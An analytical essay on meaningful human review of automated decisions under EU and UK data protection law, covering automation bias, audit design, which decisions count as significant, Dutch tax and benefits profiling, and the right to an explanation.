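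The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens contrasts an algorithm that labels a pupil a "slacker" with one that supplies data and leaves the conclusion to a person. It also suggests replacing a general risk score with specific descriptions, such as a risk of theft or of vandalism, because these require more thought from the reviewer.

Few studies have directly tested this division of labour, but related research indicates which parts to hand over. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. A total that an officer can check in a minute meets that condition, but a prediction about next year does not.

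The lender gives up some of the predictive power it paid for. It may also unintentionally return the decision to the model. For example, if company policy refuses anyone whose calculated spare income is below £200 a month, and officers never question the figure, the model has in effect decided the application.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Under deferral, a model withholds its output when it is likely to be wrong and leaves the case to a person. The opacity argument still applies to the other cases, but not to the deferred ones, since the person has no recommendation to assess. Because the ICO wants human involvement in every decision, any refusals the lender issues automatically remain solely automated.

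Deferral can also change what people do with the cases they receive. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) asked 259 American clinicians how they would treat patients with acute respiratory failure described in written cases. A model predicted whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. One group saw all its predictions. For the other group, the software hid the wrong ones and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The results below cover only the predictions the software had flagged as likely to mislead.

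| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the unneeded treatments from rising, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the condition was absent, even though the clinicians had confirmed beforehand that it did not indicate either way. A loan officer might likewise read "no recommendation" as a bad sign. The rise in missed treatments appeared mostly among clinicians who had never used such tools, so practice may help, although the experienced group also differed in other ways.

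The software in this experiment had an advantage because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide. A model in actual use has to rely on its own confidence. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) summarises research showing that medical models rarely abstain when it matters clinically, and that abstention can harm patients with under-represented conditions. A lender's model could similarly be confident and wrong about an applicant with an unusual history, whose case no person would then review.

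Making a model's confidence track its correctness is valuable where a developer can achieve it. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 people made a judgment, received a model's advice and then answered again. Four of the models were equally accurate, at 66%, but differed in how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Final accuracy ranged from 67% to 78% across the groups advised by these four models, and was higher when the model's confidence was more informative. Each group had only 21 to 23 people.

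### Pairing specialists and adding unselected cases

The Dutch regulator recommends a team approach. In lending, the loan officer would assess the applicant while a specialist examines the model, for example by rerunning it with a corrected income or checking whether the training data included similar people. This only partly answers the claim that nobody can know the model's reasons, because the specialist may learn what would change the output but still be unable to trace the full calculation.

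A lender that pairs a loan officer with a model specialist has to pay for scarce expertise, and the officer may defer to the specialist instead of the model. Having the specialist on call costs less than having one look at every file, but the officer then needs to recognise when to ask. The Colorado trial showed that groups can use a score well. Its teams had about five members and had to reach unanimous decisions, but all the members were child-protection staff, so the trial did not test pairing a case specialist with a model specialist.

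A fraud reviewer who sees only files that an algorithm flagged may come to assume that every file is suspicious. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests adding files on randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select. This doesn't answer any step of the opacity argument, but it counters the habit of agreeing with the algorithm, because the reviewer can no longer treat a file's presence on her desk as evidence of fraud.

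Reviewing unflagged cases also uncovers errors that the model misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on American food-assistance payments and counted how many jurisdictions would reach a target under different assumptions. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 by combining this with ordinary review. With perfect detection, the figures were 21 and 27. In the simulation, therefore, more jurisdictions reached the target with combined review at 60% detection than with flagged-only review at perfect detection. However, the extra reviews take staff time and intrude on people whom nobody had a reason to suspect.

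### A recruitment process before and after redesign

Recruitment needs this kind of redesign more than most fields. The ICO has found that many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a typical system in which applicants record answers to interview questions, software transcribes the answers, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants rates each person's fit from 0 to 100. Suppose 200 people apply to an employer that uses this system, and one is a warehouse supervisor with a strong regional accent. The software garbles her account of reorganising the night shifts after a flood, and the model gives her a score of 41.

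In the token version, a recruiter opens a list of applicants sorted by score, with the 140 who scored below 60 in red. She scrolls through these in 35 minutes, an average of 15 seconds each, and presses "reject all". The supervisor receives a rejection with the recruiter's name on it. The recruiter had the authority to advance the supervisor's application, but nothing on the screen gave her a reason to do so.

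In the redesigned version, the recruiter watches the supervisor's answers and reads her CV, which the model never received. She compares both with the published job requirements, recommends an interview and writes a sentence explaining why. The software shows her the model's score of 41 only after she has done this. Because her recommendation conflicts with the score, the file goes to a senior colleague who has seen neither. He also thinks the supervisor deserves an interview, and she gets one.

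Neither of them knows why the model gave her 41. But the score can't reject anyone by itself. It can only trigger a second reading. The employer can also show what each person read, when they decided and what they wrote. The process can still make mistakes. If the first recruiter had wrongly rejected the supervisor and her score had supported that decision, nobody would have read her file again, but a person would still have made the decision after watching her answers.

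### Showing that the review is real

An organisation needs both a good review process and proof that staff follow it. In August 2025, the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), asked the tax authority, the Belastingdienst, for a plan to meet the conditions for risk profiling. The Belastingdienst's response records the regulator's concern that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the Belastingdienst could not yet demonstrate that it did.

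Written reasons are the most useful evidence about an individual decision. They should mention facts about the applicant, and the software should store them before it reveals the score. A reason such as "Rent takes up two-thirds of income" suggests that someone read the file, unless the same sentence appears on 300 refusals, which suggests a template. If a language model drafts the reasons, they prove very little. Data Protection Report, summarising the ICO's 2019 post, noted that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs.

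Time records are better evidence of bad review than of good review. Nobody can review a file in 20 seconds, but a reviewer may leave a file open for 20 minutes without reading it. Averages can also hide rushed reviews. A reviewer who spends 30 minutes on one file and 20 seconds on each of the next nine averages more than three minutes per file.

An organisation can use outcomes to judge whether its reviewers were right to override the model. If a lender's officers approve 100 applicants against the model's advice, the lender can later compare their default rate with that of borrowers who scored just above the cut-off. It can't do the same for the refusals its officers upheld, because those applicants never got the loan. Grimon and Mills avoided this problem by using hospital records, which also covered children the agency hadn't investigated. A lender has no equally good source, but it could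 partly fill the gap by looking at how refused applicants managed credit from other lenders, and by planting errors to see whether officers catch them.

### An audit of planted errors

Suppose the lender's compliance team creates 40 fictitious applications and mixes them into the ordinary work of four reviewers over three months. The model appears to recommend refusal in all of them. In 20, the documents show that the recommendation is wrong. For example, the income figure might omit a second salary that appears on the bank statements. In the other 20, the refusal is right. The team needs these to identify a reviewer who catches every planted error only by reversing every refusal.

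| Reviewer | Wrong refusals caught | Right refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| B | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| C | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| D | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| All | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The reviewers caught 14 of the 20 planted errors, or 70%. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from 48% to 85%, so the lender can't tell whether its reviewers catch about half of such errors or most of them. If the lender had planted 200 errors and its reviewers had caught 140, the interval would run from 63% to 76%. The interval for wrongly reversed refusals runs from 3% to 30%.

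The most important result, which the overall figure also hides, is that Reviewer D accepted all ten recommendations, including the five that were wrong. If D caught 70% of errors on average, the chance of missing all five would be 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. The chance that at least one of four such reviewers would do so is only about 1 in 100. D is therefore probably worse than the others, but five files are too few to show by how much, and D's true rate could be as high as about 50%. The difference between C and the two reviewers with perfect records means nothing, because a single file accounts for it.

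The lender can't use A's and B's results to defend D's refusals. It should look at D's real files, including the written reasons and the time spent, and have someone else review any doubtful refusals.

The audit will overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes if the planted errors are more obvious than real ones. It may also do so if reviewers suspect a test and take more care than usual. An experiment on marking suggests a better design. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. They varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient, and whether it was labelled as coming from a human or an AI. A lender could plant both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. It could also present some recommendations as a colleague's, to learn whether its reviewers defer to the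 model in particular or to any recommendation.

### Lost savings and misplaced blame

The obvious objection to redesigning review in these ways is that it takes too long. In the recruitment example, the token review took 35 minutes. If the redesigned review takes eight minutes per reading and a quarter of the 200 files need a second reading, it takes more than 33 hours. One recruiter reading each file once, without a model, would need less than 27 hours.

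Whether the model still saves money depends on what it replaces. An employer that used to have two people read every application would have spent over 53 hours, so replacing one of them with the model saves 20. An employer that used to rely on one reader pays for almost seven extra hours, but gains a check on that reader's mistakes. Senior staff review only the disagreements, which limits the expense. An organisation that bought a model so that nobody would have to read applications must give up that saving if it wants to claim that a person read each one.

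The other main objection is that a redesigned process may still give reviewers responsibility without control. An article in Harvard's JOLT Digest discusses the "moral crumple zone", in which a person absorbs the blame for a system's failure as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. In its example, Uber reached a civil settlement with a victim's family, while prosecutors brought a negligent homicide charge against the driver who had been monitoring the automated system. Social workers who use predictive tools face similar blame, either for ignoring the data if they override the tool and a tragedy follows, or for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

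Independent evidence and enough time make this less unfair, because the reviewer can defend her own judgment. Deferral and audits may make it worse, because deferral gives her the hardest cases and an audit creates a record of her failures that her employer could use against her. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm. It says an organisation should not make reviewers responsible for overseeing the whole process or punish them for a mistake, although incorrect decisions may still have consequences.

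An audit should therefore examine the working conditions as well as the reviewer. If D had two minutes for each file and the others had ten, the lender should change the quota before it considers disciplining D.

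## Which decisions are significant enough for the rule to apply

Many organisations do not need these arrangements because their automated decisions matter too little to the people concerned. For example, Article 22 does not apply when a streaming service uses a deep neural network to choose the films on each customer's home page, even if no human reviews the choices. Even if nobody could meaningfully review a complex model, Article 22 would cover only those of its decisions that had a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

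| | Legal or similarly significant effect | No such effect |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human involvement | A tax official checks a return and sets the amount due. Article 22 does not apply. | An official reads a flagged return, asks for one receipt and closes the file. Article 22 does not apply. |
| No meaningful human involvement | A lender's system refuses an online loan application, or an employee signs the refusal unread. Article 22 applies. | A streaming service's model chooses which films to recommend. Article 22 does not apply. |

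The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, drew up a similar table for the tax authority in its *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025). The table also separates decisions that rest on profiling from those that do not, because Dutch law lets public bodies automate decisions without profiling more freely.

An organisation could use an opaque model in any of the four cells, and the same is true of a short list of rules.

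### What counts as a decision

The ICO describes a decision as "a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis", which may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. It gives the example of a lettings platform that analyses a person's past tenancies, landlords' ratings and payment behaviour, then automatically allows or blocks the lease. This counts as a decision because the system assessed how risky the person was.

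The Dutch reading is at least as broad. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) treats any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual as a decision. The regulator would have preferred a word such as "act" or "choice" in the Dutch text, because the word for "decision" has a much narrower meaning in Dutch administrative law. It argues that under a narrow reading a computer could seriously affect someone without having taken a "decision", leaving that person unprotected.

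Working out which decision to examine is harder. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), another chapter of its draft guidance, advises organisations to consider the decision, its effect and the human involvement together, since a mistake about one leads to mistakes about the others. One of its examples is a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by urgency. The urgency category determines how long a patient waits to see a doctor, and nobody reviews it during that wait. The hospital might overlook this if it regards the treatment, which a doctor chooses, as the decision.

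### Legal effects and similarly significant effects

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's legal status or rights. The ICO lists granting or refusing a public service, benefit or licence, calculating tax, and imposing penalties. Rights under a contract also count, according to the EU guidelines known as WP251. CIPL (2017), a privacy think tank, thought the guidelines described legal effects correctly and found this half of the test easier to apply.

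The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens agrees that legal effects rarely cause difficulty, and adds that they always count. An automated cut of £2 a week in a state benefit therefore counts. A practical effect counts only if it is significant, and most disputes are about whether it is.

The GDPR defines "similarly significant" only by example. A paragraph of its preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 71 UK GDPR*, lists the refusal of an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention". Both can deny a person something important without changing their existing rights.

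The Article 29 Working Party tried to generalise from these examples in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), known as WP251. According to Allen & Overy's *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR*, the draft required an effect that is more than trivial and important enough to deserve attention. The final version, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens summarises it, covers decisions that could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a long or permanent effect, or in extreme cases lead to exclusion or discrimination.

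The ICO suggests that an organisation unsure whether a decision is significant should consider how far it affects a person's finances, work, health, education, housing, access to essential services, reputation, behaviour or choices. This list is a good guide to where significant effects occur, but it gives little help in judging how large they must be. Almost every automated decision affects somebody's choices, even one that sets the order of films on a screen.

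The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens infers from the Amsterdam rulings on Ola and Uber that a decision can significantly affect someone even if it is in their favour. In its view, the test is whether this kind of decision could significantly affect people, not whether one particular decision did. If a lender automates its approvals and sends only the refusals to loan officers, the rule therefore still covers the approvals.

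### One opaque model in six uses

Suppose a company sells a deep neural network that predicts what someone will do next from a record of their past behaviour. Six organisations buy it and train it on their own data. Nobody can tell why it makes a given prediction, and each organisation acts on its output without human review. Their decisions are therefore solely automated, so whether Article 22 applies depends on the effects of those decisions.

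The first buyer recommends films. The ICO treats the choice of films as a solely automated decision that is unlikely to be significant, because it typically affects only what a person watches next. The decision could become significant if the service used its predictions to push harmful material at people likely to respond to it. The ICO gives the example of a system that profiles teenagers as susceptible and then nudges them towards unhealthy eating.

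Advertising usually isn't significant enough either. According to the law firm Mintz (2017), some companies had read "legal effects" as giving the online advertising industry broad latitude, but the draft of WP251 discouraged that reading. An ordinary fashion advert has no significant effect. But if a person in financial difficulty regularly sees adverts for online gambling, they may sign up and fall further into debt. A summary on Mondaq lists the draft's factors for advertisers to consider: how intrusive the profiling is, what the person expects and wants, how the advert reaches them, and whether the advertiser targets a known vulnerability.

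The same model could also set prices. A slightly higher price for a pair of shoes is minor, but Allen & Overy noted that the draft said personalised pricing may be significant if it effectively excludes someone from certain goods or services.

Newer advertising systems may more easily have effects significant enough for the rule to apply. In November 2026 the ICO concluded that language models and AI agents create no new set of data protection requirements for online advertising, but observed that these systems may combine people's conversations with other signals to infer things they never disclosed. A chatbot might infer from a question about overdue rent that a user is short of money. If it then shows that user adverts for gambling or expensive loans, the effect is much harder to dismiss as trivial.

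The third buyer is a bank that uses the model to set credit limits. These decisions probably count as significant, because access to credit is part of a person's financial circumstances, but the answer could depend on the amount and the person's situation. Refusing to raise a limit from £5,000 to £5,500 will hardly affect someone who never uses more than £500 of it, while a cut from £800 to £300 will matter to someone who pays for food by credit card in the last week of each month.

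Another bank freezes accounts that the model associates with fraud. According to the ICO, a freeze can be significant because of its financial impact and knock-on effects. The bank has a better case for treating the effect as minor if the model holds a single card payment until the customer confirms it by text message. Its case is weaker if the model freezes the whole account for two days, especially if the customer's rent is due on the first day.

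The benefit claim is the clearest of the six. If the model determines whether someone is entitled to a benefit, or how much they receive, the decision has a legal effect, even if the amount is small. The ICO adds that the amount may affect a person's livelihood or ability to rent a home. If the agency used the model only to choose which claims officials examine more closely, whether that decision was significant enough would depend on how being chosen affected the claimant.

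The last buyer makes an online game for children. Its system profiles them as they play and offers each child personalised advantages to keep them playing. The ICO considers this likely to have a significant effect, because it manipulates children's behaviour and can make them feel they are missing out when they play less. A model that only adjusted the difficulty of the next level, without trying to prolong play, would be closer to the film recommendations. The ICO also says that the same processing can have a significant effect on children but not on adults, who are less easily influenced and more likely to understand the commercial motive.

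The network is equally opaque in all six cases. Film recommendations and ordinary adverts normally fall outside Article 22, while the benefit claim always falls within it. Publishing every weight in the network, or replacing it with a readable scorecard, would not change whether Article 22 covers any of the six, because the effects on people would stay the same.

### When the same decision affects people differently

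An organisation that makes thousands of similar decisions may affect some people significantly and others hardly at all. The draft of WP251 recognised this for minority groups and vulnerable adults, but Allen & Overy objected that it did not explain how an advertiser should identify vulnerable people.

The ICO says that an organisation should apply the safeguards, such as human reconsideration, to all of its decisions unless it is confident that it can accurately separate the people who will be significantly affected from those who will not.

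Suppose an energy company's model withdraws a £15 monthly discount from 10,000 customers who seem unlikely to leave. This annoys 9,700 of them, but the other 300 have so little money that they will heat their homes less. The company could build a second model to find those 300. If that model identified 80% of them and wrongly picked out 5% of the rest, the company would offer safeguards to 725 people, including only 240 of the 300, and the other 60 would get none.

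To do even this well, the company would probably need data about its customers' income and health, which it has no other reason to hold. Offering the safeguards to everyone avoids both problems. It may also take less work than it seems. The company would have to inform all 10,000 customers, but if 2% of them asked for human reconsideration, its staff would have 200 cases to review.

The advice is a precaution for an organisation that does not know which of its decisions are significant. It does not make all 10,000 of them significant. A company in the EU would also need one of the legal grounds in Article 22 for its significant decisions, and offering safeguards does not provide one.

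The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens might reach a stricter result, because it asks whether a kind of decision has the potential to affect people significantly. If withdrawing a discount has that potential, the rule could cover the 9,700 as well. But almost any decision could seriously harm somebody in unusual circumstances, so this reading needs a limit on how unlikely a significant effect can be, and the regulator does not set one.

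### Small effects that add up

A decision that seems trivial on its own may be one of hundreds about the same person. In an example from the ICO, an algorithm predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets the rate of pay for each shift. If it lowered the rate by 40 pence an hour, the worker would lose £3.20 on an eight-hour shift and £736 over a year of 230 such shifts.

The Dutch cases support assessing repeated decisions together. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the effect in the Amsterdam appeal rulings was significant partly because the platforms took a series of decisions, each of which affected the driver's income. If a court looked at each shift separately, the employer could avoid Article 22 by dividing one large pay cut into 230 small ones.

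Neither regulator says how many small effects add up to a significant one, or over what period to count them. The children's game raises the same difficulty, because one personalised bonus may keep a child playing for only ten more minutes, and the harm comes from many such bonuses together.

The effects have to accumulate for the same person. If a shop's pricing model charges each of a million customers 10 pence more on one occasion, the shop gains £100,000, but no customer has suffered a significant effect. Article 22 protects individuals from decisions about them, so other law, such as consumer protection, has to address a harm that is large only in total.

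Effects can also build up when one automated judgment feeds into others. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a public body that labels someone a risk and shares the label with other authorities, which may then act on it. It considers the combined effect likely to be significant even if the label had no consequences at the body that produced it.

### Selection for investigation

Public bodies often use models to decide whom to investigate and leave the outcome of the investigation to an official. Selection does not change a person's legal position, so Article 22 applies to it only if it affects the person significantly in some other way. The Dutch state's lawyers thought it probably does. In October 2024, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens instead advised that automated risk selection needs no specific law if, among other conditions, the person faces any consequences only after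 meaningful human intervention.

The regulator applied this to income tax, where software checks every return against selection rules and selects some for an official to examine. If the software does not select a return, it issues the tax assessment automatically. That assessment has a legal effect and no human took part in it, so it is a solely automated decision. But it is based on the figures on the return, not on the profile, and Dutch law permits public bodies to automate decisions of that kind with suitable safeguards. If the software selects the return, an official examines it before setting the tax, so the assessment normally falls outside Article 22.

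A taxpayer who is selected may face extra questions, a later assessment, a greater chance that mistakes come to light or, if self-employed, a full audit of their books. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens doesn't regard any of these effects as significant. But it would treat an unannounced home visit as a serious consequence if the visit followed from the automatic selection alone. The same could apply if selection in one year led to selection in the next, or if the rules repeatedly singled out a particular group. In 2025 the regulator gave the example of chronically ill or disabled people with low incomes, whose large deductions for medical costs might trigger a check every year.

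The regulator had argued that anyone who applies for public money must expect some checking. The legal scholar Çapkurt accepts that, but objects that the decision to investigate should not depend solely on a profiling algorithm's output. If it does, Article 22 probably covers the decision to investigate itself.

This reply is more convincing on whether the selection is solely automated than on whether it is significant. A lottery would also select people without human judgment, and a request for a single receipt would be no more burdensome if a model prompted it. Çapkurt's account of a Dutch model for childcare and housing benefits is better evidence about the effects. The benefits office used this self-learning model until 2020 to pick out applications with a high risk of error or fraud. Parents under scrutiny had to produce annual statements, records of childcare hours and proof of payment,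 sometimes for several years. People with low incomes, single mothers and people without Dutch nationality were more likely to receive a high score and were repeatedly selected for checks.

The regulator's test would probably cover those repeated checks, so the regulator and its critics disagree mainly about a single, ordinary investigation. The regulator's position is weakest on the full audit. A café owner who has to close for two days to find five years of invoices loses income because of a model's prediction, even if the official finds nothing wrong.

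The two also disagree about how much the official must understand. In its 2024 advice, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens said that a decision on a home visit is still solely automated if in practice the computer makes it and the official does not know precisely how the algorithm works. That is close to the claim that nobody can meaningfully review an opaque model. Çapkurt answers that Article 22 sets no standard for the official's knowledge. The article's purpose is to prevent the score from being the only factor in the decision. By August 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens was asking for less, namely that staff understand at least in outline how a tool selects cases.

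In its 2024 advice, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also objects to opaque models on the separate ground of the right to an effective legal remedy. It says a public body may not use selection criteria that nobody can properly test, such as the weights in a neural network, because a person who suspected discrimination might be unable to prove it in court. This objection would rule out some models for risk selection even where an official carefully reviewed every selected case, but it does not make the resulting decisions solely automated.

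In a trial between April and August 2023, Amsterdam's "Smart Check" algorithm assessed 1,582 applications for social assistance and flagged 408 for a closer look. Staff then worked through a checklist of six questions, about matters such as income, assets and residence status, before deciding whether an enforcement specialist should investigate. Çapkurt concludes that this was probably not a solely automated decision, because the staff had room to judge each application. The city still dropped the algorithm because it could not be certain that the system was free of bias.

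The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection regulator, counted over 100 selection tools in use at the Dutch tax authority, the oldest from the mid-1990s. Only a few had used machine learning to set or weight their criteria. According to the tax authority, more than three-quarters of the tools involved some human intervention and almost 15% involved none. The regulator told the tax authority to find out whether the tools without human intervention produced legal or otherwise significant effects, because human intervention is required only if they do. It did not conclude that these tools were unlawful.

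### One set of scores, several classifications

Whether Article 22 applies depends on the decision and its setting, not on the model. Officials used scores from the Dutch benefits model for several purposes, for example. They selected individual applications for manual checks, where staff knew that an application had a high score but not why. They put forward 561 suspicious addresses for joint investigations with other agencies, 56 of them only because of the score. They also used the scores to help train other models.

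The manual checks might fall outside the article if staff really examined the applications, although Çapkurt reports that some may have searched for evidence to confirm the score. The selection of the 56 addresses was much closer to solely automated, and whether the article covered it depends on how the investigations affected the people living there. Training another model leads to no decision about anyone until somebody uses that model. Çapkurt adds that the authority's records are too poor to reconstruct which decisions were based on the scores alone.

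Whether Article 22 applies depends partly on how a model's output is used, so neither a supplier's guarantee nor proof that nobody understands the model can settle the question. The ICO notes that using generative AI to summarise a meeting is unlikely to have a significant effect in most cases. If an employer later feeds those summaries into a system that automatically picks staff for promotion, they become part of a significant decision, even though the language model has not changed. The employer has to reassess whether Article 22 applies whenever it finds a new use for a model's output.

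## What follows when a decision is classified as solely automated

Suppose a court finds that the lender's employee merely signed the loan refusal, so the decision was solely automated as well as significant. In the EU, the lender has broken the law unless it can rely on one of three exceptions. In the UK, it may usually make such decisions if it offers certain safeguards.

### The loan refusal under EU law

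The applicant asked to borrow €8,000 to replace her car. The lender believed that its staff made its loan decisions, so it never prepared to rely on an exception. Now that the decision is classified as solely automated, the lender needs a law that authorises it, the applicant's explicit consent, or a contract for which the decision was necessary.

A lender can rely on the first exception only if a national or EU law authorises the automated decision and lays down safeguards. The lender can't rely on consent, because the application form never mentioned automated decisions and the lender can't obtain consent afterwards. Even if the form had asked for consent, the applicant might not have given it freely if refusing meant getting no loan.

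The lender's best option is the contract exception. The lender has to assess an applicant's risk before lending to her, but it must also show why it had to do so without a human. The WP251 guidelines interpret necessity narrowly, though they accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to draw up a shortlist. A lender that pays someone to review each refusal has a weaker case, because that person could have read the applicant's file.

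If no exception applies, the lender must either stop deciding this way or make the human review meaningful. It also risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Dutch fine on Uber shows that regulators are willing to impose very large fines.

If nobody can meaningfully review an opaque model, the lender cannot comply by improving its human review. It would need an exception for every significant decision that rests on the model, and any decision without one would be unlawful.

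### The same refusal under UK law

Under the UK rules in force since 5 February 2026, the lender needs no special exception to refuse an ordinary loan automatically, but it still needs a general legal basis for using the applicant's data, such as its legitimate interest in assessing risk. Article 22C also requires it to give her information about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

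A lender that thought its staff were making the decisions has probably offered none of this, so it has broken the law too. But it can fix this without changing the model, by rewriting its letters and setting up a team to reconsider refusals.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| General rule for significant, solely automated decisions | Prohibition with three exceptions | Permission with safeguards |
| Sensitive data | Explicit consent, or a law based on substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority |
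| Human intervention on request | Required if the lender relies on contract or consent | Required for all such decisions |
| Result if the employee's review was a token one | The refusal is unlawful without an exception | The refusal is normally lawful if the safeguards were in place |

The two regimes are much closer on sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. Article 22B restricts a solely automated decision based even partly on such data. Suppose the lender's model processes bank statements that show payments to a fertility clinic and donations to a mosque. If the model uses these payments as signs of the applicant's health or religion, the stricter rule probably applies. With an opaque model, the lender may not know whether the payments are used this way. The lender can test for this by removing the payments and rerunning the model, but other entries may reveal the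 same facts.

Article 22B also bars solely automated significant decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a short list of purposes that includes detecting crime. A bank that uses this basis to process data to freeze suspicious accounts must therefore meaningfully involve a human in each freeze or find another basis for the processing.

The Secretary of State can change the safeguards through regulations, subject to Parliament's approval. The Secretary of State could add measures or specify that a particular measure does not count, for example that having an employee merely rerun the model is not human intervention.

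### How the UK rule affects the demand for reviewers

The UK rule gives lenders a reason to abandon pre-decision human review. Suppose a lender refuses 3,000 applications a month, and a proper review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing every refusal would take 750 hours a month. If the lender instead accepts that its decisions are solely automated, and 5% of refused applicants ask for human intervention, its staff would reconsider 150 cases, which would take 75 hours at half an hour each.

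That saving leaves some applicants worse off. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 refusals are wrong, and 30 of the 150 requests come from those 300 people. No human ever reviews the other 270 cases. Some of these applicants don't know the refusal was wrong, and others have already borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

Accepting the claim that review of an opaque model can never be meaningful would strengthen this incentive. If a lender's reviewers could never change how the law classifies its decisions, the lender would have no legal reason to involve them before a decision. It might keep some to catch expensive mistakes, but it could save 675 hours a month by reviewing decisions only after complaints. In the UK, an argument meant to expose token review could therefore leave fewer people with any review.

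An EU lender with a valid exception has the same incentive. A lender without one has to make its human reviews meaningful or stop using the model for these decisions. If no review of a complex model could be meaningful, that lender would have to switch to a model its staff can understand or decide without one.

### Asking for a human after the decision

The applicant uses her right to human intervention, and a more senior employee opens her file. He sees the same model score and cannot tell why it is low either.

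In August 2019, four months after their post on meaningful involvement, the ICO's Reuben Binns and Valeria Gallo addressed this right in *Fully automated decision making AI systems*. They held someone who reviews a decision after it is made to much the same standard as a reviewer who acts before it is made.

They also pointed out that if a model combines hundreds of inputs in a complex way, the applicant may not know which to dispute.

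The similarity between the two standards is a problem for the claim that nobody can meaningfully review an opaque model's output. If the claim is true, the senior employee's intervention is no more meaningful than his colleague's review was. An EU lender that relied on contract or consent could then never provide the human intervention that the GDPR requires, and a UK lender could never comply with Article 22C. Opaque models would be unlawful for nearly all significant decisions in both places. The main exception would be EU decisions authorised by law, for which the GDPR requires suitable safeguards without specifying human intervention.

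Someone who accepts the claim could welcome that result. But someone who thinks intervention after the refusal can protect the applicant has to explain how the senior employee protects her. The obvious answer is that he ignores the score and assesses her application afresh. If that review is meaningful after the refusal, it would also have been meaningful before it.

Human intervention after the decision does have some advantages. The reviewer has 150 cases a month instead of 3,000, and the applicant can tell him what went wrong. Suppose she explains that she changed her surname when she married, and that the lender has only the 14 months of credit history recorded under her new name. He finds another 12 years of punctual repayments under the old one and approves the loan.

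It also has disadvantages. He starts from a refusal that his employer has already issued, and may look for reasons to defend it. The evidence on automation bias applies to him as much as to the first reviewer. Even if he approves the loan, the dealer may already have sold the car.

Binns and Gallo also wanted intervention to lead to improvements in the system. The ICO expected organisations to record every decision an AI system made, along with whether anyone requested intervention or contested the outcome, and whether the outcome changed. If people regularly succeed in getting outcomes changed, the organisation should correct the system, and it may have to stop using the system temporarily if mistakes are serious or frequent.

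Suppose the lender reverses 60 of the 150 refusals it reconsiders. This doesn't mean that 40% of all its refusals are wrong, because people with good grounds are more likely to complain. But if 20 of those 60 applicants had changed their surnames, the lender can search its other refusals for the same error. People who never complained could then get their loans too.

### Dun & Bradstreet and the right to an explanation

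A person who wants to contest a decision needs to know something about how it was made. In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on this in case C-203/22, concerning the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the agency's automated assessment suggested she was not creditworthy enough. She wanted to know how the agency had reached its result.

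The CJEU held that a person's right to information about the logic of a solely automated decision includes a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the organisation actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough.

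An organisation with an opaque model therefore can't comply simply by publishing the model's weights. It may not need to trace the whole calculation either, because the CJEU suggested it might be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result.

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that the model would have approved her loan if her monthly income had been €2,400 instead of €2,150. Her payslips show €2,450, so she knows to challenge the income figure the lender used. The lender could have found the €2,400 figure by running the model with different incomes, even if nobody understands how it works internally.

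Such an explanation can leave out other factors that affected the decision. The model might also have approved a loan of €6,500, or the loan she requested if she had lived at her address for three more years. If the lender mentions only her income, she may never learn that her address history counted against her. The explanation must also describe what the lender actually did, so a plausible account that misstates the model's behaviour would not satisfy the ruling. A lender that uses a local explanation method therefore has to check that the method's results are accurate.

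The agency's trade secrets were also at issue. The CJEU held that an organisation that wants to protect its trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

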